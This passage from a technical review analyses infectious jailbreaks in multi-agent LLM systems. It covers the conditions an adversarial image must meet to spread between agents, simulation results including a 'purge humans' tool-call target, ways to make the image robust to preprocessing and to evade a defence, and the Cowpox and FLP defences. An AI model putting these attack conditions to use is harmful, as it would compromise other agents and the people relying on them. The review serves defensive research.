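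The reproduction number also does not determine how likely an outbreak is in a group this small. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the error. With q at one third and fixed exposure per connection, the probability of an outbreak rose from 4.6% with 16 neighbours to 19.6% with 30, with no sudden jump when the reproduction number passed 1. Under a fixed budget with q at two thirds, the reproduction number stayed at 1.2, but the probability varied with the number of neighbours, from 15.8% to 28.2%.

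They also tested the idea on six instances of grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that accepted a planted error rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.67 with five. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the prompts gave a reliability score for each source and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. Two of the six positions had a private source less reliable than the false report, so one third of exposed agents accepted the error in every network. The experiment shows that more exposures produce more adoptions when the adoption rate is fixed, but it does not measure how often a model would accept another agent's error without such scores.

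In a shared channel, exposure grows with the size of the group. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that even the most resistant model it tested would cross the threshold in such a channel with more than ten agents. Making each agent ten times harder to infect is offset if each message reaches ten times as many agents. Limiting how many agents a message can reach may therefore be as useful as making the model more resistant.

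No network shape is safest for every model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), agents running Qwen3-VL did worst in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent. They scored 37% on the paper's measure of harm, compared with 20% to 21% in a chain or a mesh. Agents running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worst in the mesh, at 36%. An equation that uses only the connections between agents and the same β for every model could not predict this reversal.

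An epidemic model may also be unsuitable when agents exchange arguments rather than files, because an agent can become gradually more confident in a claim, whereas a carrier either has the image or does not. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) represents each agent's belief as a number, which the agent updates in every round by averaging its initial view, its present view and its neighbours' views. Harm in this model does not require a threshold. If one agent never changes its view and the others give no weight to their initial views, the whole group gradually adopts that agent's view, provided its influence can reach everyone. Agents resist by giving more weight to their own initial views, whereas in an epidemic model they have to reject or lose what they receive.

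### Private information leaking along a chain

Harm can also spread down a chain of agents when nothing copies itself. A hospital might use one agent to read a patient's question, another to reason about it and a third to write the reply, each with access to different confidential records. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies how much the final reply can reveal about all these records together. In its model, agent i receives the previous agent's output O_{i−1}, some public input D_i and its own secret S_i, and produces O_i. An outsider sees only the last output, O_N.

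They measure leakage as mutual information, written I(O; S), which is how much seeing O reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if the output is unrelated to the secret. If the secret is a yes-or-no answer with even odds and the output reveals it completely, it is one bit. Suppose that each agent's output leaks at most ε_i about that agent's own secret and that the secrets are independent of one another. Asif and Amiri prove that the total leakage then satisfies

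I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) ε_i.

If every agent has the same limit ε, five agents could leak at most 31ε. The early agents contribute most to this bound because the allowance for each agent's leak doubles at every later stage. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

The doubling comes from the order of their proof, however, and the same assumptions give a much lower bound. The proof starts from the first agent and, at each stage, adds a term for everything that may have leaked earlier, so it counts early leaks repeatedly. One can start from the last agent instead:

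1. By the chain rule, the total leakage is what O_N reveals about S_N, plus what it reveals about the earlier secrets once S_N is known.
2. The first part is at most ε_N.
3. The last agent knows the earlier secrets only through O_{N−1}, so the second part is at most what O_{N−1} reveals about them.
4. Repeating the argument for O_{N−1} and so on back to the first agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

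Five agents can therefore leak at most 5ε, not 31ε. This bound still supports the warning that a system can leak more than any one of its agents, but it removes the theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. Processing a message further cannot add information about an earlier agent's secret, whereas each carrier of an adversarial image can copy it in full.

Asif and Amiri tested chains of two to five agents, using small Qwen and LLaMA models on medical questions, financial questions and a privacy benchmark. The secrets in the question-answering tests included numerical representations of private prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the medical questions, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, even though the fourth agent was meant to remove sensitive content and the fifth to check compliance. When the researchers trained the agents with a penalty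 for leakage, average leakage with five agents fell to 0.14, but the share of harmless questions answered correctly also fell, from 87% to 81%.

The theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets, which Asif and Amiri do not report. These figures average what each agent's output reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given, so they do not test the theorem. The average also rose almost linearly, from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. Agents in longer chains did reveal more about their own secrets, but the experiment does not show how much of that information reached the end of the chain.

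## Simulations in which one image compromises a population of agents

The epidemic equation predicts how fast an image spreads for a given β, but an attacker still has to make an image that agents pass on reliably. Gu and colleagues made such images and reported the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Theirs was the first infectious jailbreak of multimodal agents, meaning one that spreads from compromised agents to others without further action by the attacker.

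### What the image has to do

Gu and colleagues set three conditions for an ideal image, here written V*. It has to meet them for every possible pair of agents.

1. *Retrieval.* If V* is in the questioner's album, retrieval selects it for every plan P, so R(P, B_q) = V*.
2. *Question.* When the questioner's model receives V*, it writes a harmful question chosen in advance, for every text history H_q. In symbols, M([H_q, S₂], V*) = Q_harm.
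3. *Answer.* When the answerer's model receives V* and the harmful question, it writes a harmful answer chosen in advance, for every text history H_a. In symbols, M([H_a, S₃, Q_harm], V*) = A_harm.

If Arvene the lion had such an image in its album, its plan could still mention the hanging terrarium, but CLIP would give V* the highest score. Arvene would then send V* to Omarquy with the harmful question. Omarquy would give the harmful answer and store the image, which it could later send to another agent.

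The first condition makes β equal to 1, and the other two make α, the chance that a carrier produces the harmful output, equal to 1. Real images meet the conditions only approximately. The first condition alone is enough for the image to spread, because an agent stores what it receives even if its model ignores the image. But harmful output can help the image spread. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which harmful text enters an agent's chat history, influences its later plans and makes retrieval more likely to select the image again.

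### How the simulations worked

Most simulations had 256 LLaVA-1.5 agents, each with the default memory of three chats and ten pictures. The agents' characters and pictures came from data on the video game Animal Crossing. Gu and colleagues prepared the image using chats from a separate population, then placed it in the album of one agent in a new population with new characters.

Gu and colleagues took their harmful sentences from AdvBench, a public test set. They first gave 574 of them to LLaVA-1.5 as plain text and read the responses. The 7-billion-parameter version broke its safety rules in 28 cases and the 13-billion-parameter version in 24. They excluded those sentences and chose their targets from the rest, so the image had to elicit output that plain text had not. LLaVA-1.5 therefore did not repeat everything it was given, although this check covers only one undisguised kind of request.

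For simplicity, the harmful question and the harmful answer were the same sentence, so two infected agents in a chat would both write, for example, the same insult. An output counted only if it matched that sentence exactly. The models always chose the most probable next word, which makes exact matches easier to get, as Aichberger and colleagues found in their attacks on computer-use agents.

Gu and colleagues report two infection rates. The current rate is the share of agents that produce the harmful sentence in a given round, and the cumulative rate is the share that have produced it at least once. The current rate better measures how many agents are compromised at one time.

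### How fast the image spread

The table gives the current infection rate in populations of 256 agents, averaged over five harmful sentences. The "short" prompts led to brief, similar chats. The "role-play" prompts included instructions to behave in character, which made the agents' messages longer and more varied. For example, an agent playing a snooty mouse called Gomes Gomes selected a picture of a zen cushion and explained that it liked to unwind after being the centre of attention.

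| Change to the picture | Prompts | Round 8 (%) | Round 16 (%) | Round 24 (%) | First round at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 16.0 |
| Border 6 pixels wide | Role-play | 9.5 | 81.5 | 98.1 | 19.0 |
| Border 8 pixels wide | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
| Border 8 pixels wide | Role-play | 12.0 | 86.6 | 98.4 | 17.4 |
| Every pixel, up to 8 steps | Short | 14.1 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 16.2 |
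| Every pixel, up to 8 steps | Role-play | 10.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 18.0 |
| Every pixel, up to 16 steps | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
| Every pixel, up to 16 steps | Role-play | 10.5 | 82.4 | 98.8 | 17.6 |

With short prompts, all four kinds of image spread at almost the same speed, probably because nearly every attempt succeeded and the speed therefore depended only on which agents met. The five runs behind each average also seem to have used the same sequence of pairings, since many of the averages are whole numbers of rounds. If so, the runs are evidence that the attack works for different sentences, but they tell us little about how much the speed varies with chance pairings. The epidemic recurrence with β = 1 and no recovery predicts about 83% infection in round 16 and 90% in round 17, so these simulations ran about one round ahead of the average.

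Gu and colleagues compared the image with three attacks that don't spread in this way. In the first, the attacker compromises one new agent per round. This would reach 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds if every attempt succeeded and agents still counted as infected after they recovered. Since a picture stays in a ten-picture album for about 20 rounds, the attacker could keep only about 20 agents compromised at once.

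The other two attacks were ordinary prompt injections. One was a picture containing readable instructions to select it and write the harmful sentence. The other was a fake chat record with a similar purpose, placed in an agent's text history. Neither compromised any agent, so this comparison couldn't test whether injections spread. It is also weak evidence about newer models, since text typed into a product listing often succeeded against GPT-4o in the shopping tests by Wu, Shah and colleagues.

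### The million-agent run started with 1,024 carriers

The abstract of *Agent Smith* claims that putting the image into any one agent's memory is enough to compromise the population, and mentions simulations of up to a million agents. The caption of the opening figure describes a million-agent simulation in which the attacker gives the image to one randomly selected agent. According to the body of the paper, however, Gu and colleagues started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. The largest run they describe as starting from one carrier had 1,024 agents.

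The simulation started with 1,024 carriers to save computation. A run of 32 rounds with a million agents took nearly a month on eight A100 AI chips. Growth from one carrier to 1,024 takes about 17 rounds, so starting from one would have added roughly two weeks.

The million-agent run was one of three that started with one carrier per 1,024 agents. The populations had 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents, and their current infection rates in round 22 were 95.0%, 96.0% and 96.2%, respectively. These rates are close to the 96.3% given by the recurrence with β = 1 and no recovery. Because the recurrence depends only on the starting share of carriers, not on population size, the largest run mainly repeated the smaller ones with less random variation. Each run also used only one harmful sentence.

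The missing rounds probably wouldn't change the outcome. The runs with 256 and 1,024 agents show that an outbreak can begin with one carrier, and the larger runs show that it continues as the equation predicts. But the outbreak would take longer. By the recurrence, it reaches 90% of a million agents in 38 rounds from one carrier, compared with 21 from 1,024. The figure caption's 27 to 31 rounds to reach nearly all agents would become about 44 to 48. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate that one image can compromise a million agents in this simulated population, but Gu and colleagues did not observe this.

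Later papers repeat the claim as an observed result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an image that entered one agent and jailbroke more than a million others, and credits the finding to different researchers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues write that the attack can compromise millions of agents within a few rounds, which overstates its size and speed.

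### What slowed the spread or made it fail

Short albums slowed the image's spread because agents lost it sooner. For pictures with changes of up to 8 steps, the current infection rate in round 16 was 44% with two-picture albums, 72% with four and 86% with six. Albums longer than six pictures made little further difference. The rate reached 90% only about six rounds later with two-picture albums than with ten-picture albums.

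Gu and colleagues also report slightly slower spread with ten pictures than with six, and suggest that the additional harmless pictures compete for retrieval, but the evidence for this is weak. The rate fell from 88% to 78% for the 6-pixel border, but by at most slightly more than one percentage point for the other three kinds of image. Elsewhere in the paper, results from settings that appear identical differ by as much as 7 points, so even the 10-point drop could be mostly due to chance. Storing 15 chats instead of 3 had no consistent effect.

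Varied conversation delayed the image's spread by one to three rounds, as the role-play rows in the table show. It made the attack fail outright only when the change to the image was also small, such as a border of 4 pixels. Gu and colleagues describe three such failures. Infections rose very slowly in one, rose and then suddenly collapsed in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

In all three cases β stayed high, so carriers continued to pass the image on, but they didn't produce the exact harmful sentence often enough. New conversations probably created text histories in which the image no longer had its full effect. Somebody trying to detect an attack by checking only the agents' messages would therefore see few infections while the image was filling the agents' albums.

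Exact matching also counted some nearly successful attacks as failures. One agent changed part of an insult but left it just as offensive. Another wrote the full harmful sentence and then asked about the colour of the sky. Gu and colleagues rescored the outputs with BLEU, a measure of word overlap in which 1 is an exact match. In round 31, the three cases averaged 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63. They conclude that exact matching underestimates the attack, which is fair for abusive text. For tool calls, exact matching may be the better test, since a strict program would reject a command followed by extra text.

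Programs often resize or compress pictures when they store them, which can destroy small adversarial changes. Gu and colleagues prepared images to withstand random resizing, mirror-image flips and JPEG compression, then tested them against the same three operations. They also allowed larger changes, with a border of 16 pixels or up to 32 steps per pixel. The current infection rate still rose to about 90%, though it then fluctuated noticeably. An attacker can therefore prepare an image for known processing, but these tests did not cover processing the attacker had not expected.

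### Mixed populations and a harmful tool call

The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023. Gu and colleagues then built a population of 256 agents, half using LLaVA-1.5 and half using InstructBLIP. The attack had infected nearly all the agents of both kinds by the end.

Mixing models is therefore not a sufficient defence against an attacker who knows which models are used. Gu and colleagues made the image using both models, so the experiment did not test whether an image made for one would work on the other. Both halves of the population also used CLIP for retrieval. A population with several different retrieval systems would be a harder test, because each system would have to retrieve the image.

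In the last experiment, Gu and colleagues made the target a tool call instead of an abusive sentence. The call was a structured command to run a function called "purge" on "humans", and almost every agent wrote it before round 24. They claim in the text that the agents would then start purging humans, but acknowledge in the figure caption that the sample function is a placeholder.

In simulation, an image can make many agents reproduce a command character for character. Such a command could delete files or send messages if it were connected to a real function and the program ran it without checking it first.

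### Repeat experiments and newer models

Two other groups have rerun the attack while testing defences. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, and without a defence the share of agents currently infected peaked above 99%. But for one image in round 16, they list 61% of agents as currently infected and only 44% as ever infected, which is impossible. The rerun confirms that the image reaches almost the whole population, but its detailed figures are too unreliable to show exactly how fast it spreads.

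*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested four models, each in a population of 128 agents, with four agents starting with the image. Without a defence, every agent in all four populations had been infected at least once by round 24. The share of agents infected at the same time peaked at 100% for LLaVA-1.5, 92.2% for InternVL2-8B and 90.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. All the infection figures for InstructBLIP are identical to those for InternVL2-8B, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

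The Qwen2-VL result is the best evidence that the attack is not limited to models from 2023, but Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 both date from 2024. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no test of a spreading image on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Such a test may exist, but the evidence found so far does not show that current multimodal agents would spread an image through a population as LLaVA-1.5 agents did.

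Some steps of the attack work on newer models. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, by planting an altered picture in an agent's long-term memory. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time, and the models acted on the altered picture more readily than on an unaltered picture with the content the attacker wanted. The planted picture barely affected the agent's answers to other questions, so checks of answer quality would probably not reveal it. The tests covered storage, retrieval and the effect on one agent, but not whether that agent sends the picture to another.

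Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, found that attack images still make jailbreaks much more likely on most of the models they tested. The harmful request had little success alone or with an unrelated harmless picture. On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the connection between the attack image and the particular request lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. An infectious image would lack this advantage because the same image has to work in every conversation it enters.

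### Access to the model and artificial chats

The simulated attacker needs the internals of both the model and the retrieval system, along with sample chats from similar agents. Access to a single agent provides all of this if every agent runs the same public model, as they also do in the reruns. That assumption is realistic for a company that runs many copies of one open model, but much less so for agents whose owners choose among several closed models.

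An attacker without this access would need an image that transfers from models they can inspect. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found such transfer very difficult. Images transferred partially between models that started from the same weights and differed in later training, so a customised version of a public model may still be exposed. The more recent attacks on closed Claude models suggest that transfer has become easier for some kinds of attack. But an infectious image must also be retrieved ahead of other pictures and produce a particular output in many different conversations, on models the attacker has never inspected.

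The chat setup also makes the attack easier. Agents have no task to complete and no user who might notice that their questions have become abusive. In every round, the questioner must send a picture and the answerer must keep it. With the short prompts, the printed plan contains a long stock phrase about the agent's description and chat history before it names a picture. If most plans share this wording, one image may match them all more easily than it could match real users' varied searches. This would help explain why retrieval succeeded so reliably, though Gu and colleagues did not test it.

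Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study and *Agent Smith* both rely on a single experimental environment, and that agents with different procedures would require a different attack. Ma and colleagues also use the same chat procedure. Other researchers have therefore reproduced the effect, but only in the same kind of agent system. OpenClaw's text-based memory, for instance, would not automatically store a picture after each conversation.

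Recent tests of how attacks spread in more realistic systems mostly use text and files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reviews earlier attacks that spread through messages, emails, configuration files and the skill files of coding agents, but none that spread through images. Its own attack spreads through documents that people share at work, so the agents don't need to interact directly.

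## Experiments on stopping a spreading image

According to the epidemic equation, a defence has to lower β or raise γ until β is at most 2γ. Two research groups have tried to build such a defence, testing mostly with 128 agents in the simulation designed by Gu and colleagues. Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented Cowpox at ICML in 2025. It has a few defended agents make a harmless image that spreads in the same way as the attack image and displaces it. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), in which each agent checks its own album and deletes the attack image. They object that Cowpox leaves most agents retrieving the same picture.

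### How Cowpox works

Wu and colleagues assume that the defender controls only a few agents and cannot change the rest, which may run on other people's phones or cars. In most runs, the defender controls 4 of the 128 agents. A defended agent chats normally and also does the following:

1. *Inspect.* A language model reads the agent's answers and judges whether they are malicious. The wording of its instructions varies at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to write output that passes.
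2. *Trace.* If an answer looks malicious, the agent treats the picture that came with it as the attack image.
3. *Make a cure.* The agent alters a picture until it beats the attack image in retrieval when the chat history contains the harmful text.
4. *Replace.* The agent puts the cure in its album in place of the attack image and passes it on in later chats like any other picture.

The cure can be made from the attack image or from a harmless picture the agent has saved. A cure made from the attack image largely restores the original content. Agents' answers about this cure overlapped with their answers about the original picture, with BLEU scores of 0.82 to 0.87, compared with about zero for the attack image. Wu and colleagues optimised these cures only for retrieval, but this also removed the harmful effect.

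In one printed example, an agent named Mary receives the attack image in round 3 and passes it on in round 4. In round 25, another agent sends Mary a cure. The attack image is still in Mary's album in round 26, but the cure scores slightly higher, so Mary sends the cure instead. A cured agent may therefore still carry the attack image until newer pictures push it out of the album.

When the inspector judged each output three times and flagged it if any judgment found it harmful, it classified 89.1% of outputs correctly, wrongly flagged 7.9% and missed 3.0%. Wu and colleagues argue that misses matter little because a defended agent usually meets the attack image several times. But the inspector looks only for harmful text, so Cowpox would probably react late to an image that fills albums but produces little such text, as happened in Gu and colleagues' failed attacks.

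### The three-state model

Wu and colleagues add a third group to the epidemic model. Let x be the share of infected agents, y the share of cured agents and s = 1 − x − y the share that has neither image. The model has four rates, each of which is the chance that a questioner converts an answerer.

| Rate | Questioner | Answerer before the chat | Answerer after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Infected | Neither image | Infected |
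| δ | Cured | Neither image | Cured |
| ε | Cured | Infected | Cured |
| η | Infected | Cured | Infected |

The shares in the next round are

x_{t+1} = x + ½(βxs + ηxy − εxy)

y_{t+1} = y + ½(δys + εxy − ηxy).

Wu and colleagues prove that the infected share falls to zero if ε > η, that is, if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones. Their proof sets δ equal to ε, but the result holds for any positive δ. The change in the cured share, y, is ½y[δs + (ε − η)x], which is positive as long as some agents are infected or have neither image, so y grows until it reaches 100%. The condition does not include β, so in this model the cure eventually eliminates even an attack that spreads very fast.

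The proof depends on several assumptions. The population must be large enough for chance to average out, agents must meet at random, the rates must stay constant, and at least one agent must already have made a cure. Agents must also never lose an image, but the albums in the experiments hold only ten.

Dropping this last assumption can reverse the result. Suppose infected and cured agents both return to having neither image with probability γ = 0.1 per round. Suppose also that β = 0.8 and that the cure spreads only half as well as the attack among agents with neither image, so δ = 0.4. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.4, the condition ε > η holds, yet the attack settles at 75% of agents and the cure dies out. This happens because agents keep losing both images, and the attack reinfects most of them. Defended agents would keep making new cures, but these would keep declining too. The condition is sufficient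 again if δ is at least as large as β.

Two of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that forgetting affects how well the cure works. With smaller albums, more agents became infected at some point, because they discarded the cure as well as the attack image. Longer chat histories made the cure more effective, because the cure gets its retrieval advantage from harmful text in the history.

Ma and colleagues describe this model with a different condition, ε > β, which means that the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts healthy ones. Wu and colleagues do not state this condition, and their model does not need it. Ma and colleagues also claim that infection rises steadily and leads to widespread compromise whenever β exceeds 2γ, but it stops rising at the plateau, which can be low. For β = 0.22 and γ = 0.1, the plateau is 9%.

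### What Cowpox achieved

The table shows runs with four defended agents that made their cures from harmless pictures. Cures made from the attack image gave similar results.

| Change to the attack image | Peak infection, no defence (%) | Peak infection, Cowpox (%) | Infected in round 50, Cowpox (%) | Ever infected by round 32, Cowpox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | 99.2 | 73.4 | 3.1 | 89.8 |
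| Border 8 pixels wide | 99.2 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 92.2 |
| Every pixel, up to 8 steps | 99.2 | 54.7 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Every pixel, up to 16 steps | 100.0 | 71.1 | 3.1 | 90.6 |

Cowpox ended the outbreaks, but only after most agents had misbehaved at least once. That may be acceptable when the harmful output is an insult, but if it were a command to delete files, curing the agent afterwards would not restore them.

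As Wu and colleagues raised the number of defended agents from 0 to 16, the peak share of agents that the attack controlled fell from 100% to about 40%. Even with one agent in eight defended, the attack controlled a large part of the population for a time.

With four defended agents, infection peaked later and higher in a population of 512 than in one of 128. A likely reason is that the cure starts late and from a single agent. Under random pairing, by the time the first of the four defended agents receives the attack image, about a fifth of the population has it on average, whatever the population's size. The cure then needs more rounds to catch up in a larger population, so protecting a million agents would take many more than four defended agents.

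Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Cowpox and obtains the cure through an agent that the attacker controls. The attacker further optimised the cure into a new attack image with a higher retrieval score and released it in round 65. Infection rose again, but to a much lower peak than before. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower peak to the cure's already high score, which was hard to beat with an image that also had to produce the harmful output.

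They conclude from the same reasoning that a cure exists for every attack image, because the attacker has to satisfy two requirements and the defender only one. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof, because it leaves out the requirement that the cure be harmless. Even if a cure exists, agents may not receive it in time. The experiment covered one response by one attacker, who restarted the outbreak and could try again.

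Cowpox also worked well in a mixed population, in which Wu and colleagues randomly assigned each agent one of two models and one of two retrieval encoders. The attack spread less well there, while Cowpox was almost as effective as before. A cure only has to rank first in retrieval, so it depends on fewer of the agents' components than the attack does.

### How Foresight-Guided Local Purification works

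FLP relies on the attack making an infected agent keep retrieving the attack image, whichever character it plays. A healthy agent retrieves different pictures and writes different things when it plays different characters, so each agent tests itself for this variation before it chats with others.

1. *Simulate.* The agent takes on several invented personas, four by default, and pairs them up. Each pair goes through a whole chat inside the agent, using its real album.
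2. *Compare.* The agent measures how varied the retrieved pictures and the written messages are. It counts as infected only if both measures fall below thresholds taken from runs without an attack.
3. *Roll back.* If the simulated messages have changed sharply since the previous round, the attack image has probably just arrived. The agent deletes its newest picture and its newest chat.
4. *Search by halves.* If they have not changed sharply, the image may be anywhere in the album. The agent splits the album in two, repeats the test on each half and continues with any half that looks infected. Once a suspicious group has three pictures or fewer, the agent deletes the whole group.

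A ten-picture album splits into two groups of five and then into groups of two and three, so removing one attack image this way usually also removes one or two harmless pictures. The test is also coarse because four personas make only two pairs, so by the printed formula the picture measure shows only whether both pairs retrieved the same picture.

Ma and colleagues report that FLP cut the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95% to 5.47%, or 7 of 128 agents. In most settings, no agent became infected. When they reran Cowpox against one of the attacks, 94.5% of LLaVA-1.5 agents and 100% of Qwen2-VL agents had been infected at least once by the end.

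This comparison favours FLP, because every agent runs it, while Cowpox is designed for a defender who controls only a few agents. Even the four agents that start with the attack image run FLP, and the infection rate could be zero only because they deleted the image before their first chat. However, both papers assume an attacker with full access to the first compromised agent, and such an attacker could switch off FLP's check. The other agents could still clean their albums after each contact, but some would probably become infected first.

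### False alarms, cost and evasion

Across eight versions of the attack, FLP detected 88% to 100% of the agents with the attack image and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of those without it. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the 800 agents in this test had the image, but their accuracy and precision figures are consistent only with 30%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the attack is. In the test, 85% to 88% of alarms were correct. If only 1% of agents had the image, about one alarm in eight would be correct at similar error rates. With no attack at all, 128 agents checking themselves every round would produce about eight false alarms per round, each of which could cause harmless pictures to be deleted.

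Ma and colleagues measured deletion in a separate test with 1,000 agents, 80% of which had one or two attack images. FLP removed 97.7% of the attack images but also deleted 19.4% of the harmless pictures. That loss matters little for agents that chat about random pictures, but it could be serious for an agent whose album holds medical scans.

FLP takes 2.0 times as long with four personas as with one, and 4.0 times as long with eight, but these reported running times don't compare it with an agent that has no defence. Counting model calls gives a rough estimate of that difference. An ordinary chat takes three calls shared between two agents, or 1.5 per agent, while two simulated chats take six calls in one agent. An agent that checks itself every round therefore makes at least 7.5 calls instead of 1.5, not counting any search of its album. Ma and colleagues suggest running the checks while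 devices are idle. Using fewer personas would not solve the problem, because with two the method caught only 7.5% of agents with the attack image.

They did not test an attacker who adapts to FLP. They argue that an image must reliably produce the same behaviour to spread, and that this uniformity exposes it. This conflict is real, but it may not be enough to stop an attack. With ten-picture albums, γ is about 0.05, so an image can spread if retrieval selects it more than about 10% of the time. If retrieval selected it 20% of the time, both simulated pairs would pick it in only 4% of checks. If the agent removed it every time that happened, γ would rise to about 0.09 and the reproduction number would fall from 2 to about 1.1. The image would spread much more slowly, but it could still spread.

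### The dispute over lost diversity

Ma and colleagues' main objection to Cowpox is that agents do not really recover if they all retrieve the cure. They measure variety with entropy,

E = −Σ P(I) log P(I),

where P(I) is the share of retrievals that select picture I. If 64 questioners all choose different pictures, the entropy is 6 bits. If they divide evenly between two cures, it is 1 bit, and if they all choose the same cure, it is zero.

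In the notation of the three-state model, the entropy of the whole population satisfies

E ≤ sE_s + xE_x + yE_y + E_mix,

where E_s, E_x and E_y are the entropies within the three groups and E_mix depends only on the groups' sizes. As the cure takes over, y approaches 1, and s, x and E_mix approach zero. That leaves E_y, which is close to zero if cured agents always retrieve the same cure. Ma and colleagues conclude that Cowpox can succeed only by destroying variety.

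The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the cure stays in nearly every agent permanently and is retrieved almost every time. Ma and colleagues also prove that variety returns to normal under FLP, but they assume that FLP stops the spread and leaves healthy retrieval unchanged. Their measurements show that FLP wrongly deletes some pictures, which is evidence against the second assumption.

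Their experiments with LLaVA-1.5 confirm part of the objection. Over 64 rounds, the population retained 27% to 29% of its normal retrieval entropy with no defence, 41% to 60% with Cowpox and 100% with FLP. These totals include the outbreak, when the attack image itself reduces variety, so they do not isolate the effect of the cure. That effect can be estimated for one attack, which changed pixels by up to 16 steps. Under Cowpox, retained entropy was 52.7% up to round 32 and 42.1% up to round 64, which implies only about 31% between those rounds if normal entropy was steady. Only 7% of agents were still infected in round 24, so most of this later loss must come from the cure. The loss is large and lasting, though well short of the total collapse in the theory.

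The chat messages, however, remained about as varied with Cowpox as in a population without an attack. Ma and colleagues' index of how widely the messages vary in meaning averaged 0.47 to 0.58 with Cowpox, compared with 0.51 without an attack. Agents that retrieved the same few pictures evidently still said different things about them. The average content moved away from normal by 0.16 to 0.40, on a scale where FLP scored 0.10 to 0.12, but those averages also include the outbreak.

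Wu and colleagues acknowledge that defended agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which may make conversations monotonous, and suggest making cures from more varied pictures. They also had GPT-4o score agents' answers to ordinary requests, and the scores recovered after the outbreak. Such scores can recover even when retrieval remains less varied, because an agent can describe a picture well when somebody supplies it and still fetch the wrong one from its own album. A maintenance robot that searches for a photo of a cracked pipe and retrieves a cure instead is still failing at a task its owner needs.

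FLP does not always preserve variety either. On InternVL2-8B, retained entropy fell to 54.4% by round 64, although Ma and colleagues report no infections in that run. False alarms that deleted harmless pictures might explain the loss. Cowpox did worse on this model, at 18.2%. In the LLaVA results, each of the three methods has identical diversity figures for borders of 6 and 12 pixels, although FLP's infection rates differ, so at least one set is probably a copying error. FLP probably preserves more variety than Cowpox, but these data do not establish how much more.

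### Other defences and other agent systems

A literature search in October 2026 found no third defence designed for this simulation, though the search did not cover every venue. The evidence therefore comes from two studies of the same artificial chats. Nearly all of their infection rates equal a whole number of agents out of 128, which suggests each rate comes from a single run.

Wu and colleagues expect Cowpox to work wherever the attack does, because both use the same mechanism. But the cure needs a route to the infected agents. In a one-way chain, a cure made by the third agent cannot reach the first two. A system that no longer automatically stored strangers' pictures would block the cure along with the attack. Owners might also object to another party's defence placing altered pictures, even harmless ones, in their agents' memories.

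FLP does not depend on how the agents are connected, but it relies on healthy agents behaving differently under different personas. An agent with a narrow job, such as one that always retrieves the same floor plan and reports on the same machine, may behave much the same under every persona and so could look infected when it is working properly.

Cleaning each picture before an agent stores it would avoid both problems. A diffusion purifier adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which can also erase adversarial changes. *Visual Inception* (2026) proposes this for a single agent's memory, where it takes 0.3 seconds per picture. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. With one of them, the agent still chose correctly on 85% of attacked pages. With JPEG compression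 and other simple methods that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than this purifier did, the agent chose correctly on at most 40%.

The attackers in this comparison did not know about the purifier, so the result does not show that purification would block 85% of transmissions in a population. An attacker who knew could try many images and release one that survived cleaning, and that image might survive in most other agents too. No experiment has yet measured a purifier's effect on β in a group of agents.

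Defences for text agents work at a different point. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Peigné and colleagues with seven agents in a simulated chemical laboratory. They gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious message, which raised the share of runs without an explosion from 76.7% to 83.3%. When the memory also included warning the other agents, the share reached 90.0%. *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses a filter that rewrites agents' replies to remove malicious content. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a warning paragraph in the system prompt of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped self-spreading text from travelling beyond one further agent, even after the researchers evolved more than 150 messages to get past it.

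These methods influence what an agent writes or agrees to do. In the image simulation, where agents store images automatically, a warning or a filtered reply might reduce harmful output while the image continued to spread. These methods are better suited to agents that decide what to save and send on.

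## Self-copying messages in widely used agent software

Unlike the simulated agents, which automatically store every picture they receive, OpenClaw and similar agents do not automatically store everything. A message can spread among them only if it gets each agent to store it, act on it and send it on. Researchers call this kind of message a worm, after the computer programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

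### Two attacks from 2024

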